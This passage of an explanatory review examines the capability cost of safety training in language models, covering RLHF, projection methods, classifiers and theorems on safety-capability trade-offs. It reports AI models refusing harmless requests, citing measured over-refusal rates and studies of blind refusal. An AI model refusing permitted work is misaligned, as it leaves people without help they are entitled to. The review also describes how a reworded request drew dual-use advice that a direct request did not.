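Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to request x. The second term penalises the model π for moving away from π₀, the model at the start of the step. The third term rewards π for continuing to predict ordinary text well. These are the scores of the largest model without worked examples in the prompt. DROP is a reading test that requires some arithmetic.

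| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The pretraining text turned the loss on HellaSwag into a gain but recovered only about 15% of the loss on DROP. In a further experiment, Ouyang and colleagues found a value of γ that reversed the losses on DROP and on another reading test while hardly lowering the reward. Raising β, a simpler remedy, lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored either score. Much of the original loss therefore came from the training method.

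The last step of InstructGPT's training took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. InstructGPT learned mainly to do what users asked, and it usually complied even when the result could be harmful, so its capability losses don't measure how much a model loses when it is trained to refuse.

### Larger models and averaged models

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that modest alignment methods did not make large models less capable. Anthropic then used RLHF to train models to be both helpful and harmless. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), this training made small models worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no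 worked examples and stayed level when it contained some. RLHF also made models that had first been trained on code better at programming.

The gain without worked examples may partly come from better instruction-following. A pretrained model may get a question wrong despite having the relevant knowledge, because the task is unclear without examples. The scores with examples are therefore probably a better measure of whether RLHF changed the models' knowledge, and they show no loss or gain in the larger models.

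Another way to reduce capability losses is to average each parameter's values from before and after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that Yong Lin and colleagues (2024) also observed such losses after RLHF, and that averaging reduced them better than the other remedies they tested.

Averaging usually gives up some safety as well. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tests averaging on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Training on 10,000 safety examples raised the model's score on StrongReject, which tests how it handles harmful requests, from 44.8 to 90.5. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether it follows precise instructions, fell from 64.3 to 57.3. The averaged model scored 66.7 on StrongReject and 61.7 on IFEval. It kept 48% of the safety gain and 37% of the loss in instruction-following, so averaging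 reduced the loss by only a slightly larger share than the gain.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models learn to write out a long chain of thought before they answer in an additional stage of training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of safety training after that stage. They mainly used s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason.

They trained it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They used two data sets: DirectRefusal, in which every refusal followed the same short piece of reasoning, and SafeChain, in which the responses came with long chains of thought. They tested accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and used an automatic judge to count how many of 1,000 other harmful questions received harmful answers.

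| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the original Qwen model more accurate but much less safe. Safety training with DirectRefusal then almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 31 points, to below the original model's. Safety training with SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left many more harmful answers. The SafeChain version is 15.6 points more accurate than the original model but gives almost twice as many harmful answers.

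In two other reasoning models, a larger loss of accuracy did not bring a larger gain in safety. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA accuracy of one, made by DeepSeek, by 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO, lost 8 points of accuracy, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, so Huang and colleagues suggested that a model may lose less accuracy when the safety examples resemble its own writing.

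Huang and colleagues' experiments are too limited to support their conclusion that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training. They used a single set of training settings, and each run on s1.1-32B took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors. They also trained only on safety examples, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had mixed in other data to preserve the model's other skills.

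Later researchers tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several approaches, including better safety examples, shorter chains of thought, and freezing the parameters most important for reasoning.

### Removing the harmful part of each update

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. Each step follows a gradient, the direction that most improves performance on the current examples. A step that makes the model safer may also make it worse at mathematics. Gradient projection removes the part of each safety step that would affect other skills.

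Suppose a safety training step would change one parameter by 3 units and another by 4, and only the first change would make the model worse at mathematics. Projection removes the first change and keeps the second. The model learns safety more slowly, but stays about as good at mathematics.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* applies this idea to models with billions of parameters. If g is the safety gradient and u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular directions of length 1 that affect general skills, the method uses

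$$\tilde g = g-\sum_j \langle g,u_j\rangle\,u_j$$

The researchers estimated two such directions, one from 200 examples of helpful answers and one from 200 examples about truthfulness. They updated these estimates every few steps because the directions change as the model changes.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model first to imitate safe answers and then to prefer them to unsafe ones. StrongReject and WildChat measure how safely a model handles harmful requests, MMLU tests general knowledge, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

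| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: plain training | Qwen: projection | Llama: before | Llama: plain training | Llama: projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

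On Qwen, projection recovered almost all the instruction-following that plain training had lost, with little change in safety. On Llama, it recovered 60% of the lost instruction-following but left the model less safe than plain training did, especially on WildChat.

The paper also reports an average percentage change over ten tests, which makes the method look better than the individual scores do. On Qwen, projection raised this average from 34.0% to 42.7%. SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of those 8.8 points. The scores on it differ by only 2.5 points, but the starting score is near zero, so a small difference becomes a large percentage. Without SimpleQA, plain training has the higher average on Llama, 31.4% against 28.6%. That result is no more reliable, because it depends on WildChat, where plain training raised a low starting score by 276%. The researchers advise readers to look at the individual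 tests.

### Projection in reasoning models

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar projection with reinforcement learning on both safety and reasoning tasks. It changes a safety step only when the step conflicts with the reasoning gradient, and leaves alone any step that would also improve reasoning.

They proved that the total loss of reasoning performance after T steps is at most

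$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t^2\,\|d_t\|^2$$

where η is the size of each step, d is its direction and L measures how quickly the gradient can change. Projection stops a step from harming reasoning at first, but the effect may change before the step ends. Smaller steps reduce this risk. With steps half as large and twice as many of them, the bound falls by half, provided that the gradients keep the same size. The bound covers only the reasoning measure used in training, so other skills could still suffer.

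The measured losses were small. On five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, the average score changed from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion, and from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues report only MMLU of the five tests, and that score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

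The 7-billion-parameter model lost more programming skill than the averages suggest. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, while its scores on three of the other tests rose slightly. Projection explains only part of the result. Removing it lowered the model's score from 33.7 to 32.5 on LiveCodeBench and from 93.1 to 90.6 on MATH500. Leaving out the reasoning tasks lowered the LiveCodeBench score further, to 30.1, so practising general skills during safety training helped here too.

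### Training only selected attention heads

A developer can also restrict which parts of the model each update affects, instead of changing the update's direction. Language models contain many attention heads, small components that determine which earlier words the model uses as it processes each new one. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained only the heads where safety seemed to conflict least with other skills. This resembles using separate components for ordinary and attacked photographs.

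They gave each head h a conflict score before training:

$$C(h)=\frac{1-\cos(g_{\text{safe}},\,g_{\text{util}})}{2}\cdot\exp\!\big(\tilde H_{\text{gen}}-\tilde H_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

The first factor is 0 if the gradients for safety and general skills point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. For the second factor, Cai and colleagues switched off each head in turn, measured the effect on general accuracy and on refusals, and ranked the heads from 0 to 1 on each effect. A head with a gradient cosine of −0.6 and ranks of 0.9 for general skills and 0.2 for safety has a first factor of 0.8 and a second of 2.01, which multiply to a score of about 1.6. A head with a cosine of 0.2 and ranks of 0.3 and 0.8 scores about 0.24, so it is a better place to train safety.

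They divided the heads into four equal groups by score and trained one group at a time on 10,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. They also trained a random quarter of the heads for comparison. They measured general skill as the average score on four tests of knowledge and mathematics, and safety as the average score on three tests.

| Heads trained | Llama: general skill | Llama: safety | Qwen: general skill | Qwen: safety |
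|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 |
| Quarter with most conflict | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 |
| Quarter with least conflict | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 |

On Llama, training all the heads lowered general skill by 29.3 points. Training a random quarter of them avoided 21 points of that loss, and choosing the quarter with the least conflict avoided another 3.5, so most of the improvement came from training fewer heads rather than from choosing them well. On Qwen, training fewer heads also accounted for most of the improvement in general skill, but it made the model less safe.

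Training all the heads caused an unusually severe loss. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 87.4 to 20.8. Cai and colleagues found that the model often stopped writing out its working. One problem asks for the total number of frogs in two lakes, one with 45 frogs and the other with 20% fewer. The model answered 66 without any calculation, while the version with only selected heads trained worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 81. Training on refusals with little reasoning may have had a similar effect on the models that Huang and colleagues tested with DirectRefusal, although they did not establish the cause.

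PCGrad, a projection method, avoided most of the loss in general skill even when Cai and colleagues trained every head. Llama scored 59.7 and Qwen 74.1. When they used PCGrad and trained only the heads with the least conflict, Llama's score rose to 64.8 with almost the same safety, and Qwen's barely changed, at about 74.2.

### Whether the comparisons used well-tuned baselines

A new method can look good because researchers ran the competing methods with poor settings. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argued in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should choose training settings that meet a capability goal before comparing safety. They studied the reverse problem, in which training a model for a new task makes it less safe, but their argument also applies to safety training.

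The researchers tested SafeLoRA, a method meant to keep a model safe while it learns a new task. SafeLoRA projects the parameter changes onto the difference between the model's parameters before and after alignment training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics with several settings and saved a version after each pass through the data.

| Version | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
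| Ordinary training, most accurate version | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |

The safest version of SafeLoRA lowers accuracy by 19 points, but the most accurate version lowers it by less than 1 point, with only slightly more harmful answers. On a larger Qwen model, SafeLoRA's most accurate version was safer than ordinary training and also more accurate (81.6% against 76.8%). On a set of science questions, however, even the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the Llama model lost 4 points and gave more harmful answers.

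Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that a loss of capability can be mistaken for a loss of safety. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge often labeled these meaningless answers unsafe.

By this standard, the evidence for the new safety methods is incomplete. Cai and colleagues used the same learning rate and one pass through the data for every method. This isolates the effect of choosing different heads, but training all the heads might harm general skills much less at a lower learning rate. A fair test would tune each method separately until the resulting models were equally safe, then compare the models' general skills.

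The main comparison in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* includes a baseline that mixes 10,000 general examples into the safety data. On Qwen, this mixture lowered the StrongReject score from 95.5 to 73.2. A smaller share of general examples might preserve more safety, but the ablations do not vary the mixture. The researchers did test four schedules for updating the directions in their own method, using a version that trained the model only to prefer safe answers. IFEval scores ranged from 59.9 to 63.4, and three of the four were below the 63.2 from plain training. The researchers list comparisons with stronger baselines, using equal computation, as future work.

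Averaging also remains competitive on some measures. On Llama, it scored higher than projection on IFEval (62.1 versus 57.7) but lower on StrongReject (83.3 versus 94.5). To compare the two methods properly, the researchers would have to vary the weights in the average until both models were equally safe.

Sun and colleagues compared their method with many published ones, but those differed from it in several ways at once. Their test of the method with and without projection is more informative because it changes only that part, and it shows a small benefit from projection.

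The new methods show that crude safety training loses more capability than necessary. It is not yet clear how much of the improvement comes from projection or head selection, because better settings for ordinary training might produce some of it.

### Refusing harmless requests

A safety-trained model can keep its reasoning ability and still become less useful by refusing harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested this with prompts that look dangerous but are not. Their 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. When they added harmless prompts to the training, the refusal rate fell to 22.3%, but the safety scores also fell by about 3 points. The test prompts are deliberately difficult, so a model would refuse far fewer requests in ordinary use.

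The model that lost a little reasoning ability appears to be the same one that refused 47.7% of the prompts, because the two have identical safety scores. The mathematics and programming tests contain no such prompts, so they could not reveal this drawback.

Some developers leave the language model unchanged and use separate programs, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, to check requests and answers. This avoids damaging the model's skills, but it takes extra computation and can block harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's first version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate for user requests by 0.38 percentage points.

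*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later Anthropic design that checks every exchange with a classifier that uses little computation and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. Suppose a careful check takes 20% as much computation as answering the exchange, and the quick check takes 0.5%. If 5% of exchanges need the careful check, the average overhead falls from 20% to 1.5%. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% and 40 times less computation than with a single classifier that examined every full exchange. That single classifier was not the 2025 system, so dividing the 2025 system's 23.7% by 40 would not give the new overhead. The redesign still removed much of the cost, so that part was method cost.

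### Losses that developers intend

Developers sometimes want a model to lose a capability. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

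A broad definition of the alignment tax includes this loss of 9.5 points, but the loss was the purpose of the change. A method that restored the score would defeat the safety measure. If removing the material also made the model worse at ordinary programming, that would be a side effect, and developers could try to avoid it. The distinction is less clear for people who defend computer systems. They need some of the same skills as attackers, so even the intended loss makes the model less useful to them.

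An average over many tests can mix the two kinds of loss. If a hacking test were one of ten equally weighted tests, Moonshot's change would lower the average by almost a point even if every other skill stayed the same.

### Whether the tax disappears when model width is considered

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) argues that the alignment tax is an artefact of ignoring a model's width, the number of values it uses internally to represent each word or part of a word. Among eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models did better on HellaSwag but worse on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and the correlation between the two scores was −0.989. When Amin divided both scores by each model's width, the correlation became +0.963. The correlation also changed from negative to positive in four other model families.

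Dividing two quantities by the same number can create a positive correlation by itself. Take four invented models whose widths double each time.

| Width | First score | Second score | First score ÷ width | Second score ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | 40 | 42 | 20 | 21 |
| 4 | 50 | 39 | 12.5 | 9.75 |
| 8 | 60 | 36 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The original scores have a correlation of exactly −1, because the second falls by 3 whenever the first rises by 10. After both are divided by width, the correlation is +0.99, because the widths grow faster than either score changes, so both columns fall from top to bottom. Even if every model had the same two scores, the divided scores would have a correlation of +1.

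Logarithms show the effect in general. For scores a and b and width w,

$$\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\log\tfrac aw,\log\tfrac bw\right)=\mathrm{Cov}(\log a,\log b)-\mathrm{Cov}(\log a,\log w)-\mathrm{Cov}(\log b,\log w)+\mathrm{Var}(\log w)$$

The last term is always positive when widths differ. If width varies much more than the scores do, this term outweighs the others, regardless of how the scores are related. In the Pythia family, width grows about tenfold from the smallest model to the largest.

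Amin acknowledges that a shared denominator can produce a spurious positive correlation, and offers evidence that does not rely on division. Amin compared how a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters represents reasoning prompts and truthfulness prompts. The similarity fell from 0.725 inside the model to 0.639 at the output, and rose to 0.805 when Amin used a wider output layer. This suggests that width affects how the model represents the two kinds of prompt, but it does not show that a wider model would answer more truthfully.

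The study also does not measure how safety training changes a model's capability. In the main comparison, Amin tests whether two scores rise together as models grow, using models that had received no safety training. To test whether width affects the change in capability, researchers would need to give the same safety training to models that differ in width but have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining data, and measure each model's capability before and after.

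## Proved limits on safe language models

Experiments can show that a better training method makes a model lose less capability, but only a proof that covers every possible method could show that the remaining loss is unavoidable. Several papers contain theorems about the limits of safe language models, but some cover only one method, and others rest on assumptions that real systems do not meet.

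### The most reward for a given divergence

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the best possible trade-off between two quantities from InstructGPT's training formula. One is the reward, the score that a reward model gives an answer. The other is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model π has moved from the original model π₀. For a single request, it is

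$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers y.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time, refuses with an explanation 10% of the time, and refuses curtly 10% of the time. The reward is 1 for either refusal and 0 for complying. One training method raises each kind of refusal to 40%, which gives a divergence of 0.83. Another makes the model refuse curtly 80% of the time and never with an explanation. The average reward is the same, but the divergence is 1.39. The best possible model with that divergence would refuse 96% of the time.

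The best model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the penalty on divergence, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the example, a β of 0.36 makes each refusal about 16 times as likely relative to complying, which produces the 40%, 40% and 20% of the more efficient method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the gain in average reward is then exactly

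$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi^*)\big]$$

where π* is the best model. No method can gain more reward with the same divergence from π₀, even if it does not use this penalty in training.

Researchers can estimate the limit without training anything. They sample answers from the original model, score them, and give each answer a weight of e^(r/β). The gain is the weighted average reward minus the plain average. In the example, 200 of 1,000 answers are refusals with a weight of 16, and the other 800 are compliant answers with a weight of 1. The weighted average is 0.8 and the plain average is 0.2, so the gain is 0.6. Researchers can estimate the divergence from the same samples, and repeating the calculation for different values of β traces the whole frontier.

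Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared four methods against this limit. Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged, generates N answers to each request and returns the one with the highest reward. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning, and DPO trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on responding safely to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and a model with 1 billion on summarising Reddit posts. The table shows the largest gain in reward within the range of divergence they studied.

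| Method | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

Best-of-N came within 2% of the limit on both tasks, while the trained models reached 55% to 77% of it. Poor tuning probably does not explain the whole gap, because the researchers tried 13 to 18 settings for each training method on each task. Tuning did matter for PPO, whose largest gain on the safety task ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 depending on the settings.

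This is a rare case in which researchers have measured existing methods against an attainable limit. The trained models fall short because of the methods used to train them, since best-of-N gets closer to the limit. But best-of-N needed almost 10,000 answers per request to approach the limit at the largest divergences. That is an alignment tax of about a million per cent by Leike's measure, which counts extra computation.

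The limit depends on the original model and the reward, and a faulty reward model can make a high score worthless. In the example, if the reward model wrongly gives an answer one extra point, ideal training makes that answer 16 times as likely as it should be relative to the others. Halving β allows more divergence from the original model and raises the factor to 256. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging many reward models removes their independent errors, but not the errors they share.

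Divergence also does not measure lost capability. In the example, the model diverged by 0.83 on a harmful request, which need not affect its mathematics. If its chance of answering an arithmetic question correctly fell from 90% to 50%, the divergence on that question could be as low as 0.51. The theorem therefore limits how much reward a given amount of change can produce, but it does not show that a safer model must be less capable.

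### Steering a model's internal representations

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about capability in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. Steering changes a model's behaviour without further training. Developers compare the model's internal numerical values for, say, harmful and harmless responses, and find a direction that separates them. While the model runs, they add s times that direction to its internal values, where s is the strength of the steering.

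Wolf and colleagues scored behaviour from −1, when every answer is undesirable, to +1, when every answer is desirable. They measured helpfulness by the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. If the steering direction separates desirable from undesirable answers well enough, then

$$\text{behaviour}\ \ge\ \tanh(as+\operatorname{artanh}B_0)\qquad\qquad \text{helpfulness}\ \le\ \frac{P_0}{P_0+(1-P_0)\,k\,(1+c^2s^2/2)}$$

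Here B₀ and P₀ are the values without steering, and a, c and k are positive constants that depend on the model and the question. The bound on behaviour rises roughly in proportion to s at first, while the bound on helpfulness falls with the square of s.

The square appears because steering disturbs unrelated answers at random. Suppose it multiplies the weight of one wrong answer by e^0.1 and the weight of another by e^−0.1. The two factors average 1.005, so the total weight of the wrong answers rises by only 0.5%. Doubling the disturbance raises the increase to 2%, four times as much.

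The table applies the formulas to a model that behaves well 25% of the time and answers 90% of unrelated questions correctly, with a = 1, c = 0.5 and k = 1.

| Steering strength | Desirable answers, at least | Correct answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 90% |
| 1 | 71% | 89% |
| 2 | 95% | 86% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 75% |

The first step adds 46 points of good behaviour but lowers the limit on correct answers by only about 1 point. Going from 2 to 4 adds only 5 points of good behaviour but lowers the limit by 11.

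The proved bound is weaker than it appears in the table, because Wolf and colleagues found that k was at most about 0.5. With k = 0.5, the limit on correct answers starts at 95%, above the model's actual 90%, and falls below 90% only at strengths above 2.8. The theorem therefore does not prove that weak steering reduces accuracy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 13B, however, accuracy did fall slowly at first and then faster, as the formula predicts. At a strength of 2.5, behaviour had changed substantially but accuracy had fallen only modestly.

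The loss in the steering theorem depends on the assumption that steering disturbs other tasks at random. Wolf and colleagues checked this assumption for steering, but noted that ordinary training may not have the same effect, because it makes many small changes and can take several behaviours into account. Gradient projection avoids changes that affect other skills, and *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu et al., 2026) proves that its version of the method preserves a model's core capabilities. The loss in the theorem therefore comes from steering, not from safety in general.

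### When safety and task data share prompts

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, studied models that learn a new task while also training on safety examples. Let λ be the weight of the safety examples. They proved that the loss of performance on the task is at most

$$\lambda\sum_{x\ \text{in both}} D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu_{\text{safe}}(x)\,\|\,\mu_{\text{task}}(x)\big)$$

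where D(x) is the share of the safety data with prompt x, and the two μ's are the answers that the safety data and the task data require. The sum covers only prompts that occur in both data sets. If there are none, or if both data sets require the same answers to them, the bound is zero.

This result is an upper limit on the loss of capability, not a minimum as the paper's title suggests. It assumes that the model can learn the right answers to every prompt and that training finds the best solution. Under these assumptions, safety training causes no loss unless the two data sets give different answers to the same prompt. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, the loss was smallest for programming, whose prompts had little in common with the alignment data. But the alignment data were general instructions, such as requests for summaries, rather than harmful requests, so the experiments did not measure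 the loss from learning to refuse.

### Filters that never make a mistake

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and filter its output. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) studied such filters in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They proved that if the model can produce every possible finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only when some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the rules.

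For some rules, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it breaks the rule. Suppose the rule forbids any program that would delete a file when run. A program might delete a file only after finishing a long calculation, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether its calculation will ever finish. A filter that blocks all the forbidden programs must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones.

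The theorem assumes that every finite text is a possible output, which is false for any model with a maximum output length. Such a model has a finite number of possible outputs, so a complete list of correct verdicts exists, even if nobody can compile it. The theorem also sets no minimum for how often a filter makes mistakes in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks only an arbitrarily small share of outputs. A low average error rate is less reassuring when users search for the filter's mistakes, since they can repeat any they find.

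A different safeguard avoids the problem with the deleted files by monitoring the program as it runs and stopping it just before it deletes anything. This works perfectly if the monitor can detect every action and stop it in time.

### Advice that attackers can also use

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (October 2026) examined a conflict that comes from the users rather than the model. They asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said a coworker might try to make them unhappy and asked what to watch for, it listed typical tactics with examples. Someone who wants to hurt a coworker could ask the second question and use the list.

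To find out whether an AI could always word its advice so that it helped only the intended victim, they modelled the situation as a game. A defender and an attacker each choose a strategy, and whatever one gains the other loses. The AI can calculate more than either of them. If the attacker can calculate at least as much as the defender and can also solve systems of linear equations, three conditions cannot all hold:

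- In every game, the AI's advice enables the defender to find her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker cannot find his best strategy.
- The AI gives both of them the same advice, because it cannot tell them apart.

Suppose a defender can guard either the north gate or the south gate. An attack on an unguarded gate costs her 2 in the north and 1 in the south. Her best strategy is to guard the north gate two thirds of the time, which makes her expected loss two thirds wherever the attacker strikes. An attacker who knows this strategy can find his own best strategy by solving 2q = 1 − q, where q is the probability that he attacks the north gate, which gives q = 1/3. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which ones are worth using. The attacker can identify them from the defender's strategy, and then he only has to solve linear equations.

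Real conflicts rarely meet all the assumptions, since an attacker usually has aims besides hurting the defender. The games in the main theorem are hard only in a technical sense. Ordinary software can solve them, but computer scientists believe that using many processors at once would not greatly speed this up. Mattsson and colleagues prove a similar result for a game that is probably much harder to solve.

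Harm in the theorem also means helping the attacker find his best strategy, which may not leave the defender worse off. If the defender at the gates follows the advice, she loses no more than two thirds on average, however well the attacker plays. People who never received the advice might lose more.

The three conditions also require complete help, so the theorem does not determine how much partial advice can achieve. Another of the paper's games has four equally likely states. In two of them, only the defender's choice affects the outcome, and in the other two, only the attacker's choice does. Without advice, each player wins half the time. If the AI announces the state every time, the defender still wins half the time. If it announces the state only when the defender's choice matters, she wins three quarters of the time and the attacker learns nothing useful.

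Sometimes no such separation is possible. Suppose both players search for a treasure hidden in one of two places. If only one picks the right place, that player keeps it all, and otherwise they split it equally. If only the defender knows where it is, she gets three quarters of it on average. If both know, each gets half, the same average as if neither knew.

### Knowledge with harmless and harmful uses

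Dual-use knowledge serves both harmless and harmful purposes. Limiting its harmful use can make a model less helpful to legitimate users if the model cannot tell its users apart. Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same request for such knowledge, 950 for a legitimate purpose and 50 to cause harm. A model that sees only the text must treat them all alike. If it may help no more than 5 of the people who intend harm, it can answer only a tenth of the requests, however intelligent it is, so it helps only 95 of the legitimate users.

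More information about the users changes the task. If a developer's credential check admits 90% of the legitimate users and 10% of the others, the model can help 855 legitimate users and still only 5 who intend harm. Similarly, fairness requirements that conflict when base rates are unequal no longer conflict when predictions are perfect. Mattsson and colleagues note that developers already give only approved organisations early access to some of their most capable models. A model could also ask follow-up questions, though attackers may lie if the knowledge is worth the effort. Checking users more closely reduces their privacy.

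Many refusals of harmless questions are avoidable, even when the questions resemble hazardous ones. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) compares a model's internal representations of harmless virology questions and hazardous biology questions. Along the main direction of variation, 43% of the harmless questions fell in the region that contained 90% of the hazardous ones. After ordinary refusal training, the model was equally likely to refuse harmless and hazardous questions at the same position, and it refused all questions at the hazardous end. Another method trained the model both to predict the answer and to refuse. That model still refused up to 100% of the hazardous questions, but no more than about a third of the harmless ones, even among those most similar to hazardous questions. The model could therefore distinguish many questions that ordinary training had taught it to treat alike.

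Models also refuse when no dangerous knowledge is involved. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested models on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models helped in 12% of cases where a useful answer required dangerous knowledge, and in only 40% of cases where it did not.

Some of the loss in helpfulness also comes from treating each request as a choice between a full answer and a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to give general information about dual-use subjects while leaving out dangerous details. This made the models safer on dual-use requests and more helpful overall. For cybersecurity, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against refusing whole topics and proposes judging each request by how much it would help attackers and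 defenders.

A tradeoff between safety and capability is still unavoidable when legitimate users need the dangerous details themselves. A vaccine researcher may need the same laboratory procedure as someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. Unless the developer can find out who is asking, the model must either refuse the researcher or risk helping the other person.
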